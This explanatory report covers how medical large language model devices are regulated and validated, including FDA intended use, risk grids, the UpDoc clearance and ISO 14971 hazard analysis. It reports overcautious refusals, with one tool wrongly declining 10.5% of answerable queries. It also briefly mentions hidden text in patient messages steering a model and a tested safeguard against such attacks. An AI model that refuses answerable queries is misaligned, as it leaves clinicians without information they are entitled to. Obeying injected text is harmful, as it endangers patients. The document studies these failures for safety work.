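# Showing that a medical large language model is safe and effective: validation, benefit-risk judgement and patient harm

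## Medical language models and the law on medical devices

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Companies now use LLMs to build medical products that draft doctors' notes, suggest diagnoses, or answer patients' questions about symptoms such as a cough. A wrong answer from some of these products can injure someone, so a company that sells one for a medical purpose usually has to show that it is safe and that it works. Regulators are still working out how companies should show this for a product that may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

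The example throughout is an invented product. A company further trains another firm's model and sells it to clinics as an assistant. The assistant reads messages from adult patients and advises self-care, an appointment or urgent care, and a nurse checks its advice.

### The model and the product around it

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, usually draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a token's score is z, its probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. A high T evens out the probabilities, and a T close to zero makes the top-scoring token almost certain to be picked. Because the draw is usually random, two runs on the same patient message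 can differ at one word and then produce different advice.

A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies build products. Its training dataset is so large that even its developers typically cannot know everything in it, according to *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For the clinic assistant, that dataset might be several thousand old patient messages, each paired with the advice an experienced nurse gave.

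The product includes more than the fine-tuned model. The company writes standing instructions that go in front of every patient message. It may add retrieval, a search step that finds a relevant document, such as the clinic's own protocol for headaches, and pastes it into the model's input. Filters divert certain messages or replies, for example by sending any mention of chest pain straight to a person. The interface determines what the patient can type and how much of the message the nurse sees beside the advice. A change to any of these can change what happens to a patient even if the model stays the same, so a model's score on a medical exam is weak evidence about the product. The FDA appears to agree. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's idea of evaluating the "final user-facing device" rather than the foundation model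 alone.

The company that sells the assistant is responsible for all of it, including the parts it did not make. The FDA applies its existing rule for off-the-shelf software, under which a manufacturer that builds on someone else's program remains responsible for the device even though it gives up control of that program's life cycle. This is awkward with foundation models because the manufacturer may be unable to find out how the model was trained or on what data, and the model's owner may change it.

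### Why a representative sample is not enough

Older medical AI is easier to test than language models. For example, to test software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays, the maker collects several hundred X-rays like those hospitals will use, runs each one once, and compares the marks with radiologists' readings. The share of correct answers serves as an estimate of the software's accuracy on all future X-rays. This works because the input is always an X-ray, the software gives the same output each time for the same X-ray, and the output is either right or wrong.

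Patients, by contrast, can type anything. Twenty symptoms that may each be present or absent make about a million combinations (2 to the power of 20), not counting ages, medicines or spelling mistakes. In the passage Eglovitch quotes, the FDA concedes that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing to be practical.

Size is probably only part of the difficulty. A random sample of a thousand people can describe a country of millions, but the maker of the assistant cannot sample at random from messages that nobody has written yet, and patients may well write differently once they know that software reads their messages first. The FDA notes that small changes in phrasing can also change the output, so a good answer to one message is weak evidence about similar messages. A single run no longer establishes how the assistant will answer even that same message.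 Most clinic messages are about coughs and repeat prescriptions, so the few that describe a stroke in odd words, which matter most, hardly affect an average.

### When software is a device

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if, among other criteria, its maker intends it for diagnosing disease or other conditions, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Its legal status therefore depends on its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it. The FDA determines intended use from what the company says about the product, how it designed the product, and the circumstances in which it distributes it, not from the maker's private thoughts. The indications for use are narrower and name the patients and conditions for which the device is meant, here adults who write to their clinic.

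Software may fall outside the definition of a medical device. If it is a device, the FDA either oversees it actively or, because the risk is low, does not enforce the requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion.

Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, blurs these lines because a product's design counts as evidence of its intended use, but may not limit what the product outputs. The FDA gives the example of an app in which a user enters a herb and a drug and reads whether the literature reports an interaction. The agency normally exercises enforcement discretion over a simple lookup tool of this kind. A generative version sold for the same purpose might also recommend a different herb and drug, which is treatment advice. In another FDA example, a program that summarises a consultation adds a diagnosis that the doctor never raised. A maker who wants a product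 to stay outside device law therefore has to control its output as well as its advertising.

### Medical uses that escape review

General consumer chatbots are the largest exception. People constantly ask them about symptoms, but their makers do not generally offer them as medical products, and the trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that she considers this one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. The exemption depends much more on the maker's claims than on how people use the product.

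Some software that advises clinicians also escapes. Congress excluded it from the device definition in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exclusion. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
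2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. The previous version, from 2022, had drawn complaints that its conditions had no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers that a specific directive fails the third criterion, so such software remains a device in law. But the agency will now use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to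 enforce the device requirements, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The clinic assistant as described does not qualify for the exclusion, which covers only advice to professionals. The FDA says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. If the company redesigned the assistant so that only the nurse saw the advice, it could meet the third criterion, because a registered nurse counts as a health care professional. But the examples in the guidance suggest that it still would not be excluded. The FDA can exercise enforcement discretion for a tool that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into one care pathway, but not for the same tool used for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient may need immediate care. The FDA also holds that software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth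 criterion, since the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. Time pressure also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An assistant used to identify urgent cases is therefore very likely a device in either form.

The fourth criterion is generally hard for LLM products to meet. One example in the guidance is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It counts as a device even though nothing about it is urgent, because the doctor isn't told which inputs it used, which variables drove the suggestion, or whether the test data were independent of the training data. A company that fine-tunes another firm's model may not know enough to provide all of this information.

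The third group is wellness products. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also revised on 6 January, covers low-risk products that makers offer only for a healthy lifestyle. An app may claim to help manage stress, and it may track sleep and exercise which, "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety", but it may not claim to treat an anxiety disorder. Under the revised text, a wellness product may suggest that a user see a professional when a reading is out of range, as long as it names no disease, does not call the reading abnormal and recommends no treatment. The FDA adds that falling under this policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective, and the same caution applies to the other exemptions. Purely administrative software and teaching tools for clinicians are also generally not devices.

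### Classes and routes to market

The FDA regulates the remaining devices according to their risk. Class I devices, which have the lowest risk, are subject to general controls, including registration, a quality system and injury reporting, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices may also have special controls, which the agency writes for a particular type of device; for generative AI, these could include monitoring after launch. Class III is for devices with the highest risk. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) sets out the three routes a maker can take when a device needs review.

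| Route | Which devices | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Low to moderate risk, with a comparable device (the predicate) already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate, that is, as safe and effective, judged by intended use, technology and, where needed, performance tests |
| De Novo request | Low to moderate risk, with no predicate | Controls can give reasonable assurance that this new type of device is safe and effective |
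| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | The device is safe and effective for its intended use on its own evidence, without leaning on a comparison |

The 510(k), the FDA's largest premarket programme, is poorly suited to generative AI. Even where an older, non-generative device has the same intended use, the FDA thinks a generative device would likely have different technological characteristics that raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, which prevents a finding of equivalence. A generative predicate would solve this problem, but MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. The first makers should therefore expect to go through De Novo or premarket approval. A successful De Novo request creates a device type that later makers can cite as a predicate, so the first product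 authorised this way will strongly influence what is required of later ones.

The European Union also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Its Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa at least, in IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess devices in class IIa and above. The EU AI Act treats AI in a device that needs this assessment as high-risk and adds duties on data, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, those duties start for medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a company planning an EU launch needs to check which date is in force.

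Great Britain still regulates medical devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU law and put much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare conformity themselves. Its regulator, the MHRA, is looking for a more suitable framework. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, from the professional society for regulatory affairs, reports on US and British officials discussing that work in Boston in October 2026.

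### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA discussed generative AI at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, in November 2024, and mental-health devices at a second meeting a year later. Many companies then expected draft guidance. On 18 August 2026, the FDA instead published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public.

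The FDA's approach centres on an assessment of competence "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted by Eglovitch). A medical board cannot watch a candidate treat every possible patient, so it sets examinations, requires supervised practice and infers from these that the doctor will cope with other patients. The FDA's version starts with benchmark tests that don't involve patients, followed by clinical confirmation of how the device performs. A grid of risk levels could determine how much of each a device needs.

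The comparison deals with the sampling problem by not trying to cover all the inputs. It is less clear whether the inference from tested to untested cases holds as well for software. An examiner who has seen a doctor handle chest pain can safely assume, from long experience with doctors, that the doctor will also recognise it in a misspelt message. That assumption is not justified for an LLM whose answer may depend on the phrasing. Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist writing on a law blog, objects on other grounds in *Regulating a Moving Target*. She considers the two parts to be essentially verification and validation, the ordinary device tests, under new names. She also finds nothing in the paper on how a maker should write the design requirements that pass marks are supposed to follow from, a question that arguably comes first.

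The discussion paper has no legal force. Guidance does not bind makers as statutes and regulations do, though it records the agency's current thinking, and this paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that it proposes no change of policy and does not convey what evidence the agency will expect in applications. The agency also leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. Lenz thinks the ideas for review before sale fit present procedures, while those for control after sale may need new powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper also omits two things developers would most like to know: which generative functions count as devices, and how the risk grid corresponds to Classes I to III.

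Comments closed on 19 October 2026. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, there were more than 500, and their advice varied widely. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. It points to the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, after which key guidance took years to appear. During those years the agency made policy one product at a time. It authorised the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law. These plans list changes a maker may make without a new submission.

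## Writing the intended-use claim

A company's statement of intended use also determines what it has to test. "Helps clinics manage patient messages" would suit an advertisement, but no test could show it to be false. A testable claim names the user, the patients, the condition, the task, the software's degree of independence, the setting and the exclusions. For the clinic assistant, it might read:

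> The assistant is for patients aged 18 or over who write to their clinic in English, through its website, about a new or worsening symptom. It recommends self-care, an appointment or urgent care, and gives a short reason. A registered nurse approves or changes each recommendation before the patient receives it. The clinic runs the assistant only while a nurse is on duty. The assistant is not for symptoms in pregnancy, and it does not diagnose or advise on prescription medicines.

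Most of these phrases help define the tests. The age limit and the language determine whose messages belong in the test set. The company can compare three fixed levels of advice with clinicians' judgement, but it would have nothing to compare if the assistant merely "discussed" symptoms. The word "before" probably matters most, because a nurse who must approve each recommendation can stop a wrong one. Without that word, "a nurse checks the advice" could also describe a nurse who reads the messages a day later and can only phone the patient afterwards.

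Excluding a use from the claim does not stop people from using the assistant that way. Parents will write about their children from their own accounts, whatever the instructions say. The company still has to test such messages, but the test is whether the assistant notices that they are excluded and hands them to the nurse.

### Splitting the claim into sub-claims

No single study can test the whole claim, so the company can split it into parts, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Two of the terms below are common in work on triage. Under-escalation means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-escalation means advising more urgent care than the patient needs.

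| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Patients can describe their symptoms through the website and understand the reply | Usability tests with patients, including people who read poorly or seldom use computers |
| The assistant recognises messages outside the claim and passes them on without advice | A test set of excluded and borderline messages, including attempts to argue it out of its limits |
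| It recommends the level of care that a panel of clinicians considers right, and under-escalates no more often than a limit fixed in advance | A benchmark of realistic messages, then real past messages from clinics |
| It gives the same advice when a patient repeats or rewords a message | Repeated runs and paraphrases |
| Nurses notice and correct wrong advice at their normal workload | A study with nurses in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong |
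| Patients get suitable care at least as safely as under the clinic's present system | A clinical study in working clinics |
| All of this stays true when the model or its surroundings change | Repeat tests and monitoring in use |

The company also has to combine the assistant's error rate with the share of errors that nurses catch. If the assistant under-escalates 4% of urgent messages and nurses catch three quarters of those errors, 1% of urgent messages still get the wrong advice. A company that tested only the model would report 4%, and one that assumed nurses catch every error would report zero.

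A list like this one partly supplies the design requirements that Lenz found missing from the FDA's paper, because each row needs a number before testing begins.

### The FDA's risk grid

How strong the evidence has to be depends on the risk, which the FDA's discussion paper proposes assessing on two axes. The first is what the software function does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists four positions on this axis: information that does not direct anyone to act, information that does, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

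A score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke is non-directive information, a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs action, and prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders is taking action. The consequences can differ widely within a category. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, gives further examples from the FDA's paper. Three of them are only information, but advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

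Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As the software becomes more independent, fewer people can stop a wrong output, so harm becomes more likely. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the grid's first axis reflects how easily an error can reach the patient, not how often the model makes one. A good model and a poor one with the same job therefore occupy the same place on the grid.

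The clinic assistant directs action. A wrong answer about a sore throat may do little harm, but the same function also answers messages about chest pain, so the company should probably place it according to the worst cases it could plausibly receive. The company could argue for a lower position if it excluded such messages from the claim and showed that the assistant reliably passes them to a person.

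Several things can move a product on the grid:

- **Who reads the output.** The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, since patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It asks the same about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field.
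- **Where the conversation goes.** A chat may begin with the common causes of headaches and end by telling the patient to stop taking a tablet. The FDA is looking at risk over the whole course of realistic conversations. If the clinic assistant can ask follow-up questions, a test on single messages will miss this drift.
- **How specific the advice is.** An output can become more directive as it becomes more personal or more specific, even if it avoids words like "should", as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less so.
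- **Whether anyone can check it.** The FDA may place measurements, signal processing and laboratory-type tests higher for consequences, even when they direct nobody to do anything, because users often cannot verify the result.

For tools that decide how urgently a patient needs care, the FDA is considering errors in both directions, so sending everyone to urgent care would not be enough to show that the assistant is safe. Under-escalation can delay treatment, while over-escalation can cause unnecessary care and anxiety, and patients may eventually stop trusting the advice.

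The grid does not specify how much evidence a company should collect. The FDA suggests that testing and monitoring could increase with risk, but Covington notes that the agency does not describe the scrutiny it would expect in each region of the grid. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the grid by design creates no binding evidence requirements, though the firm thinks it probably reflects how the agency is thinking about classification.

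The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation-model developers, commented on the grid on 19 October. It supports using the two axes to guide risk management and evidence, but does not want them to become a second classification system alongside the legal one. Its main criticism is that manufacturers and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on the grid. It agrees that a disclaimer does not make advice less directive, and wants the FDA to explain what does, with worked examples from different fields of medicine. It also fears that if requirements rise sharply from one category to the next, companies could be tempted to design devices to fit the lower category instead of designing for the actual risk.

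The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It wants the FDA to consider the whole path from output to clinical action, including who reviews the output, how qualified they are and how urgent the matter is. A tool that collects points for discussion at a future visit differs from one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The argument seems right, though the Chamber's members have an obvious interest in lighter requirements. It would help the clinic assistant, whose output goes through a nurse before reaching the patient, but only to the extent that the nurse catches errors, which is one of the sub-claims the company has yet to prove.

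### UpDoc's claim and its evidence

A narrow claim can help a product get FDA clearance. The Californian company UpDoc makes software, also called UpDoc, that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. In a clearance letter dated 23 December 2025 (submission K253281), the FDA (2025) found the software substantially equivalent to the d-Nav System, an older insulin-dose calculator into which patients type their readings.

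The cleared indication is for patients aged 18 or over with diagnosed type 2 diabetes, and the label excludes type 1. The prescription-only product is intended for use by those patients and trained health care providers. It gives instructions for insulin treatment based on a plan that the provider has specified.

The design keeps the software close to that task. The clinician uses a web portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. At home, the patient uses a keypad, chat or voice to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. The cloud software, made up of a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service", computes the next dose from the clinician's settings. By default, each adjustment can raise or lower the dose by at most 20%. The software does not interpret symptoms. If the patient reports a symptom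 that the clinician's protocol does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the evidence in general terms. The company submitted software documentation covering requirements, testing, risk analysis and cybersecurity, at the level for a "major" concern because a wrong insulin dose can injure someone. It also submitted human-factors studies, which test whether the intended users can operate a product without dangerous mistakes. The participants were clinicians and adults with type 2 diabetes who varied in their experience with technology and in how well they managed their condition. The FDA concluded that users could operate the device safely, but did not publish the number of participants or their error rates. It marked clinical studies "Not applicable", and the company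 wrote in its summary that "No clinical testing was performed."

Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) cites a 2023 paper in *JAMA Network Open* on an earlier trial of related technology, in which patients reached their optimal insulin dose sooner and controlled their glucose better than under standard care. The trial ended in December 2022, three months before UpDoc was founded, so it is evidence for the general method but not for the product the FDA cleared.

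### Did the FDA clear a language model?

UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 as the first for medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models". The FDA's documents do not confirm this. Neither the letter with its attached summary nor the decision summary uses the term "large language model". They refer to a conversation service, voice and chat interfaces, and an "UpDoc Agent", any of which a company could build without an LLM. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) found that the public record identifies no foundation model, prompts or model version. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* links the announcement to the December letter, but attributes the statement about LLMs to the company.

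The announcement also appears to conflict with the government's count of authorised devices, which still included no generative ones when MedTech Dive reported it nine months after the clearance. Both could be correct if the FDA doesn't count a device as generative when its language model only collects the data, or if the FDA's review didn't cover the model. Innolitics raised a third possibility in June, that the announcement referred to a newer clearance that was not yet public. The public documents don't show which explanation is right, so another company would be unwise to cite UpDoc as proof that the FDA has accepted an LLM.

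UpDoc's announcement is also broader than the indication. It describes a platform that adjusts medications, helps with lab orders and coordinates with care teams, whereas the FDA cleared it for giving insulin instructions. Marketing like this can widen a product's intended use beyond its evidence.

### What a narrow claim leaves unproved

UpDoc's narrow claim matched d-Nav's intended use, so the company could use the 510(k) route instead of the longer De Novo process, and it needed no clinical study. Fixed dosing rules are also far easier to test than free text, because each set of readings and settings has one correct dose, which the company can check like any other calculation. The change plan that the FDA authorised with the device requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic.

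The conversational part can still introduce errors. Suppose a patient says, "It was 140 this morning, no, sorry, that was last night." If the software records 140 as the fasting value, the rules will correctly compute a dose from the wrong number. If a patient mentions in passing that she felt faint and the software doesn't log it as a symptom, the safety lock won't operate. Innolitics argues that the main danger in a design of this kind is that the model will extract the wrong facts or send them to the wrong place, rather than invent a dose.

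The public documents contain no figure for how accurately the conversation service does this. The human-factors studies may have covered it, and the safeguards reduce the harm from an error. At the default limit, a wrong reading could raise a dose of 30 units by at most 6 units in one adjustment. A repeated error could raise it again three to ten days later, up to the clinician's maximum.

The makers of the clinic assistant could copy this design. The model would only extract symptoms from the message, and a protocol written by clinicians would choose the level of care. The makers would then have to show only that the model records the right facts, which is easier than showing that it gives the right advice. But patients describe far more kinds of problem than an insulin protocol has to handle, and any message with a symptom missing from the protocol would go to the nurse. The company here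 wants the model itself to choose the advice, so it has to prove that the advice is right.

### Can a general-purpose model keep to its claim?

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, a 2025 article by Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt on the EU's Medical Device Regulation, argues that the usual sequence for managing risk fails for LLMs fine-tuned for medicine because their use does not stay fixed. In that sequence, which the authors call "forward-walking", the maker defines the intended use, estimates and reduces the risks that follow from it, and then monitors them. The discussion so far has assumed that a company can work this way.

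One example is a tool that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of lung cancer. A doctor uploads an X-ray and asks the tool to look for signs of cancer, which is the intended use. Another doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The model answers that too, so the product now serves patients with any kind of lung disease, although the maker has not assessed it for them. The second doctor only had to phrase the request differently and did not have to bypass any safeguard.

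Onitiu and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning involves trade-offs that can create new hazards, which a maker will not find by reading the statement of intended use. They add that other risks, such as fabricated facts, belong to the model in general and become visible only when many people use it. They therefore propose that the maker start with the possible users, hazards and uses, examine the options and trade-offs for each, and define the intended use last.

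Nobody seems to have answered the article directly, but there are at least three possible replies. The first, a legal one, is that EU rules already require makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, as Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge, so a maker could count a request about an abscess as one such misuse. This works for the misuses a maker thinks of, but users can type many others into an open text box.

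Another reply to the objection is to restrict what the product can do. UpDoc's patients can say what they like, but the software can only compute a dose by the clinician's rules, give one of a few set instructions or lock. The objection is much weaker against such a design than against a tool that answers any question about an X-ray. The clinic assistant falls between the two. It has three levels of advice, but it also writes a reason in free text, where it could name a disease or suggest stopping a medicine, both of which the claim excludes.

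The third reply is to measure how well the model keeps to its purpose. The FDA's paper includes this among its proposed benchmark tests. Under its proposal, excessive refusals would also count as a failure. The Chamber similarly prefers tests of defined tasks to broad judgements of "competency". Neither approach fully answers the objection, since someone still has to decide which departures from that purpose to test for. A careful maker would probably draft the claim, look for ways users could take the model outside it, and then revise the claim or the design. This is close to what Onitiu and colleagues recommend, and it leads into the analysis of hazards.

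In the AI Airlock, a British trial, companies test difficult regulatory questions on their own products with advice from the medical device regulator, the MHRA. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes a study by TORTUS AI, whose software transcribes consultations and uses an LLM to write clinical notes for the clinician to review. TORTUS self-certified the software as Class I, the lowest risk class. If the model added a diagnosis or a treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, the software would be functioning as a higher-class device, which TORTUS calls "scope drift".

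TORTUS divided each note into chunks and measured the share that contained drift, with and without a system that detects and reduces fabricated content. In simulated consultations, the system cut drift from 2.2% of chunks to 0.3%, a reduction of about 86%. In real consultations, it cut drift from 2.9% to 1.3%, a reduction of only about 55%. A second safeguard, which blocks instructions that conflict with the intended purpose, worked well against deliberate attacks in simulation but made little difference in real use, probably because clinicians rarely attempt such attacks.

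These results come from a company's tests of its own product, and the MHRA states that the case studies are not its policy. The 1.3% drift rate is per chunk, so the share of notes affected could be much higher. If notes had 20 chunks each and drift occurred independently in each chunk, about 23% of notes would contain drift.

In its introduction to the case studies, the MHRA distinguishes unintended output from output the maker designed. It treats fabricated or omitted content as a safety risk, for the maker to handle through risk controls and monitoring. Output designed to prioritise patients or support decisions may instead extend the intended purpose and raise the device's class. This gives regulators a workable rule for classification, but a patient can suffer the same injury either way. The rule also becomes harder to apply once a company knows from its own monitoring that its model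 regularly suggests diagnoses and leaves it unchanged, because the behaviour then looks less like an accident. The makers of the clinic assistant should therefore set a limit in advance on how often its written reasons may go outside the claim, and measure the rate on real patient messages.

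## Tracing how a wrong output harms a patient

Most wrong answers from a medical LLM injure nobody, because the patient ignores the advice, the nurse corrects it, or the illness gets better by itself. Before the company sets limits on errors, it has to work out which ones can reach a patient and what harm they could cause. Device makers use the method in ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed as current in 2025.

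### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

The standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone or something to a hazard. In an electrical device, the mains voltage is a hazard, a cracked cover that lets a finger touch the wire creates the hazardous situation, and the shock is the harm.

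Software that gives advice fits this scheme less neatly. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, by the Johner Institute, a device-regulation consultancy, points out that information cannot injure anyone directly and is only one link in a chain of causes. Suppose a patient writes to the clinic that her arm has felt "heavy and stupid" since breakfast, which could be a stroke. The model recommends an appointment, the nurse approves it, and the patient waits at home until she has permanently lost the use of the arm. The company could call the wrong advice the hazard, the untreated hours at home the hazardous situation, and the disability the harm. Another company might apply the terms differently, but it matters more that the company records every link, because each is a chance to stop the error.

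Jos van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by the convener of the group responsible for the standard, explains the steps of risk analysis. The maker describes the intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, lists the device features that affect safety, identifies hazards and the sequences of events that could follow, and estimates each risk. One hazard can lead to several situations, and one situation to several harms, so each combination needs its own row in the hazard table. Late diagnoses of a stroke and of a broken wrist belong in different rows, even if the model made the same kind of mistake.

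### Why severity and probability are separate

The company estimates the two components of risk, severity and probability, separately, partly because they rest on different evidence. A neurologist can describe what an untreated stroke does without seeing the software, but the probability of that harm depends on how often the model errs, how closely the nurse checks its output and how many patients with strokes write to the clinic. A single score would also hide differences that people care about, since a thousand unnecessary trips to urgent care might receive the same score as one death.

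Looking only at deaths would be just as wrong, because, as Van Vroonhoven warns, a less severe harm may happen so much more often that it carries the greater risk. He also describes an optional way to split the probability of harm, P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The split suits the clinic assistant because product tests can estimate P1, while P2 has to come from medical knowledge of how a delay affects patients.

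Makers of ordinary software often cannot estimate how likely an undiscovered bug is to cause trouble, because software does not wear out the way hardware does. BSI's *Medical device software guidance on the application of ISO 14971*, written for an earlier edition of the standard, therefore advises them to judge most risks from software faults on severity alone. LLM errors, however, are often common enough to count, so a maker can test a model on thousands of messages and find that, say, 5% of the urgent ones got the wrong advice. That figure applies only to messages like those in the test. It does not show how often someone will deliberately try to mislead the model, so the maker may still have to judge that risk on severity alone.

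ISO 14971 does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer must set its own criteria in a plan and reduce any risk that exceeds them. It must first try to design the device so that the hazardous situation cannot occur, then add protective measures such as barriers and alarms, and only then rely on warnings, instructions and training. If the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is still too high and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the benefit. If the benefit is too small, the manufacturer must change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon the product.

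This order affects how much credit to give the nurse's check. The check is arguably a protective measure if the software holds back every reply until a nurse approves it. If the manual only tells clinics to have a nurse look at the advice, the check is an instruction, which is the weakest kind of control.

There is little official guidance on applying any of this to LLMs. In June 2026 ISO published a specification on the risks of machine learning in medical devices, but it excludes LLMs and generative AI (ISO, 2026). The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants in a British workshop in February 2025 thought ISO 14971 was a useful foundation but needed additions for LLMs. They noticed, for example, that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect invented content.

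### Ways a language model can fail

The table below applies the main types of failure to the clinic assistant. The last column covers detection by the user, and its entries are judgements that the company would have to test.

| Failure | Example | Would the nurse notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The written reason mentions a normal blood test that the patient never had | Probably, if the nurse compares it with the message or the record |
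| Omission | The reply to a patient with a knock on the head leaves out vomiting as a danger sign | Only if the nurse thinks of it unprompted |
| Under-escalation | A patient with sudden weakness in one arm gets an appointment next week | Often, if the nurse reads the whole message |
| Over-escalation | A patient with a cold gets urgent care | Yes, but the nurse may let it pass because it looks safe |
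| False reassurance | The level of care is right, but the reply adds "this is nothing serious", so the patient ignores later symptoms | Easily missed, because the level is right |
| Wrong dose | The reason suggests more paracetamol than the label allows | Yes, if the nurse reads the reason and not just the level |
| Drift out of scope | The reason names a disease or suggests stopping a tablet | Yes, but the nurse may find it helpful and leave it |
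| Agreement with the user's mistake | The patient blames indigestion for chest pain, and the model goes along | Less likely if the same wording persuades the nurse |
| Uneven performance | Patients who write poor English get less urgent advice for the same symptoms | Hardly ever, since the pattern appears only across many messages |
| Manipulated input | Text in the message, perhaps hidden, steers the model to a different answer | Not if the screen doesn't show the text |

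Omissions probably deserve more attention than they get, because the nurse can see an invented fact on the screen but will notice a missing warning only by remembering it. Reducing either kind of error can also increase the other. The MHRA workshop looked at SmartGuideline, an AutoMedica tool that answers clinicians' questions from British clinical guidelines and declines to answer when it finds nothing relevant. In 333 tests it produced no major inventions (ones that could mislead a clinical decision), but in 35 (10.5%) it wrongly replied that it lacked the information. The general model GPT-4o made 6 major inventions in 80 tests (7.5%) and never declined to answer. AutoMedica has since worked on reducing the refusals. A refusal at least lets the clinician see that the information is missing and look elsewhere, which a fluent answer with one warning missing does not.

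Several of the other failures have appeared in tests of consumer chatbots. *The risks of AI-generated health advice*, a 2026 editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, cites a study of four chatbots whose answers left out emergency precautions for miscarriage, recommended water for infants, and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history.

Drift looks much more common when a company counts whole documents instead of chunks of text. The low rates that TORTUS found per chunk correspond to possible drift in about 39% of real notes without its safeguard and 20% with it, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). A clinician reading those notes would come across possible drift several times a day.

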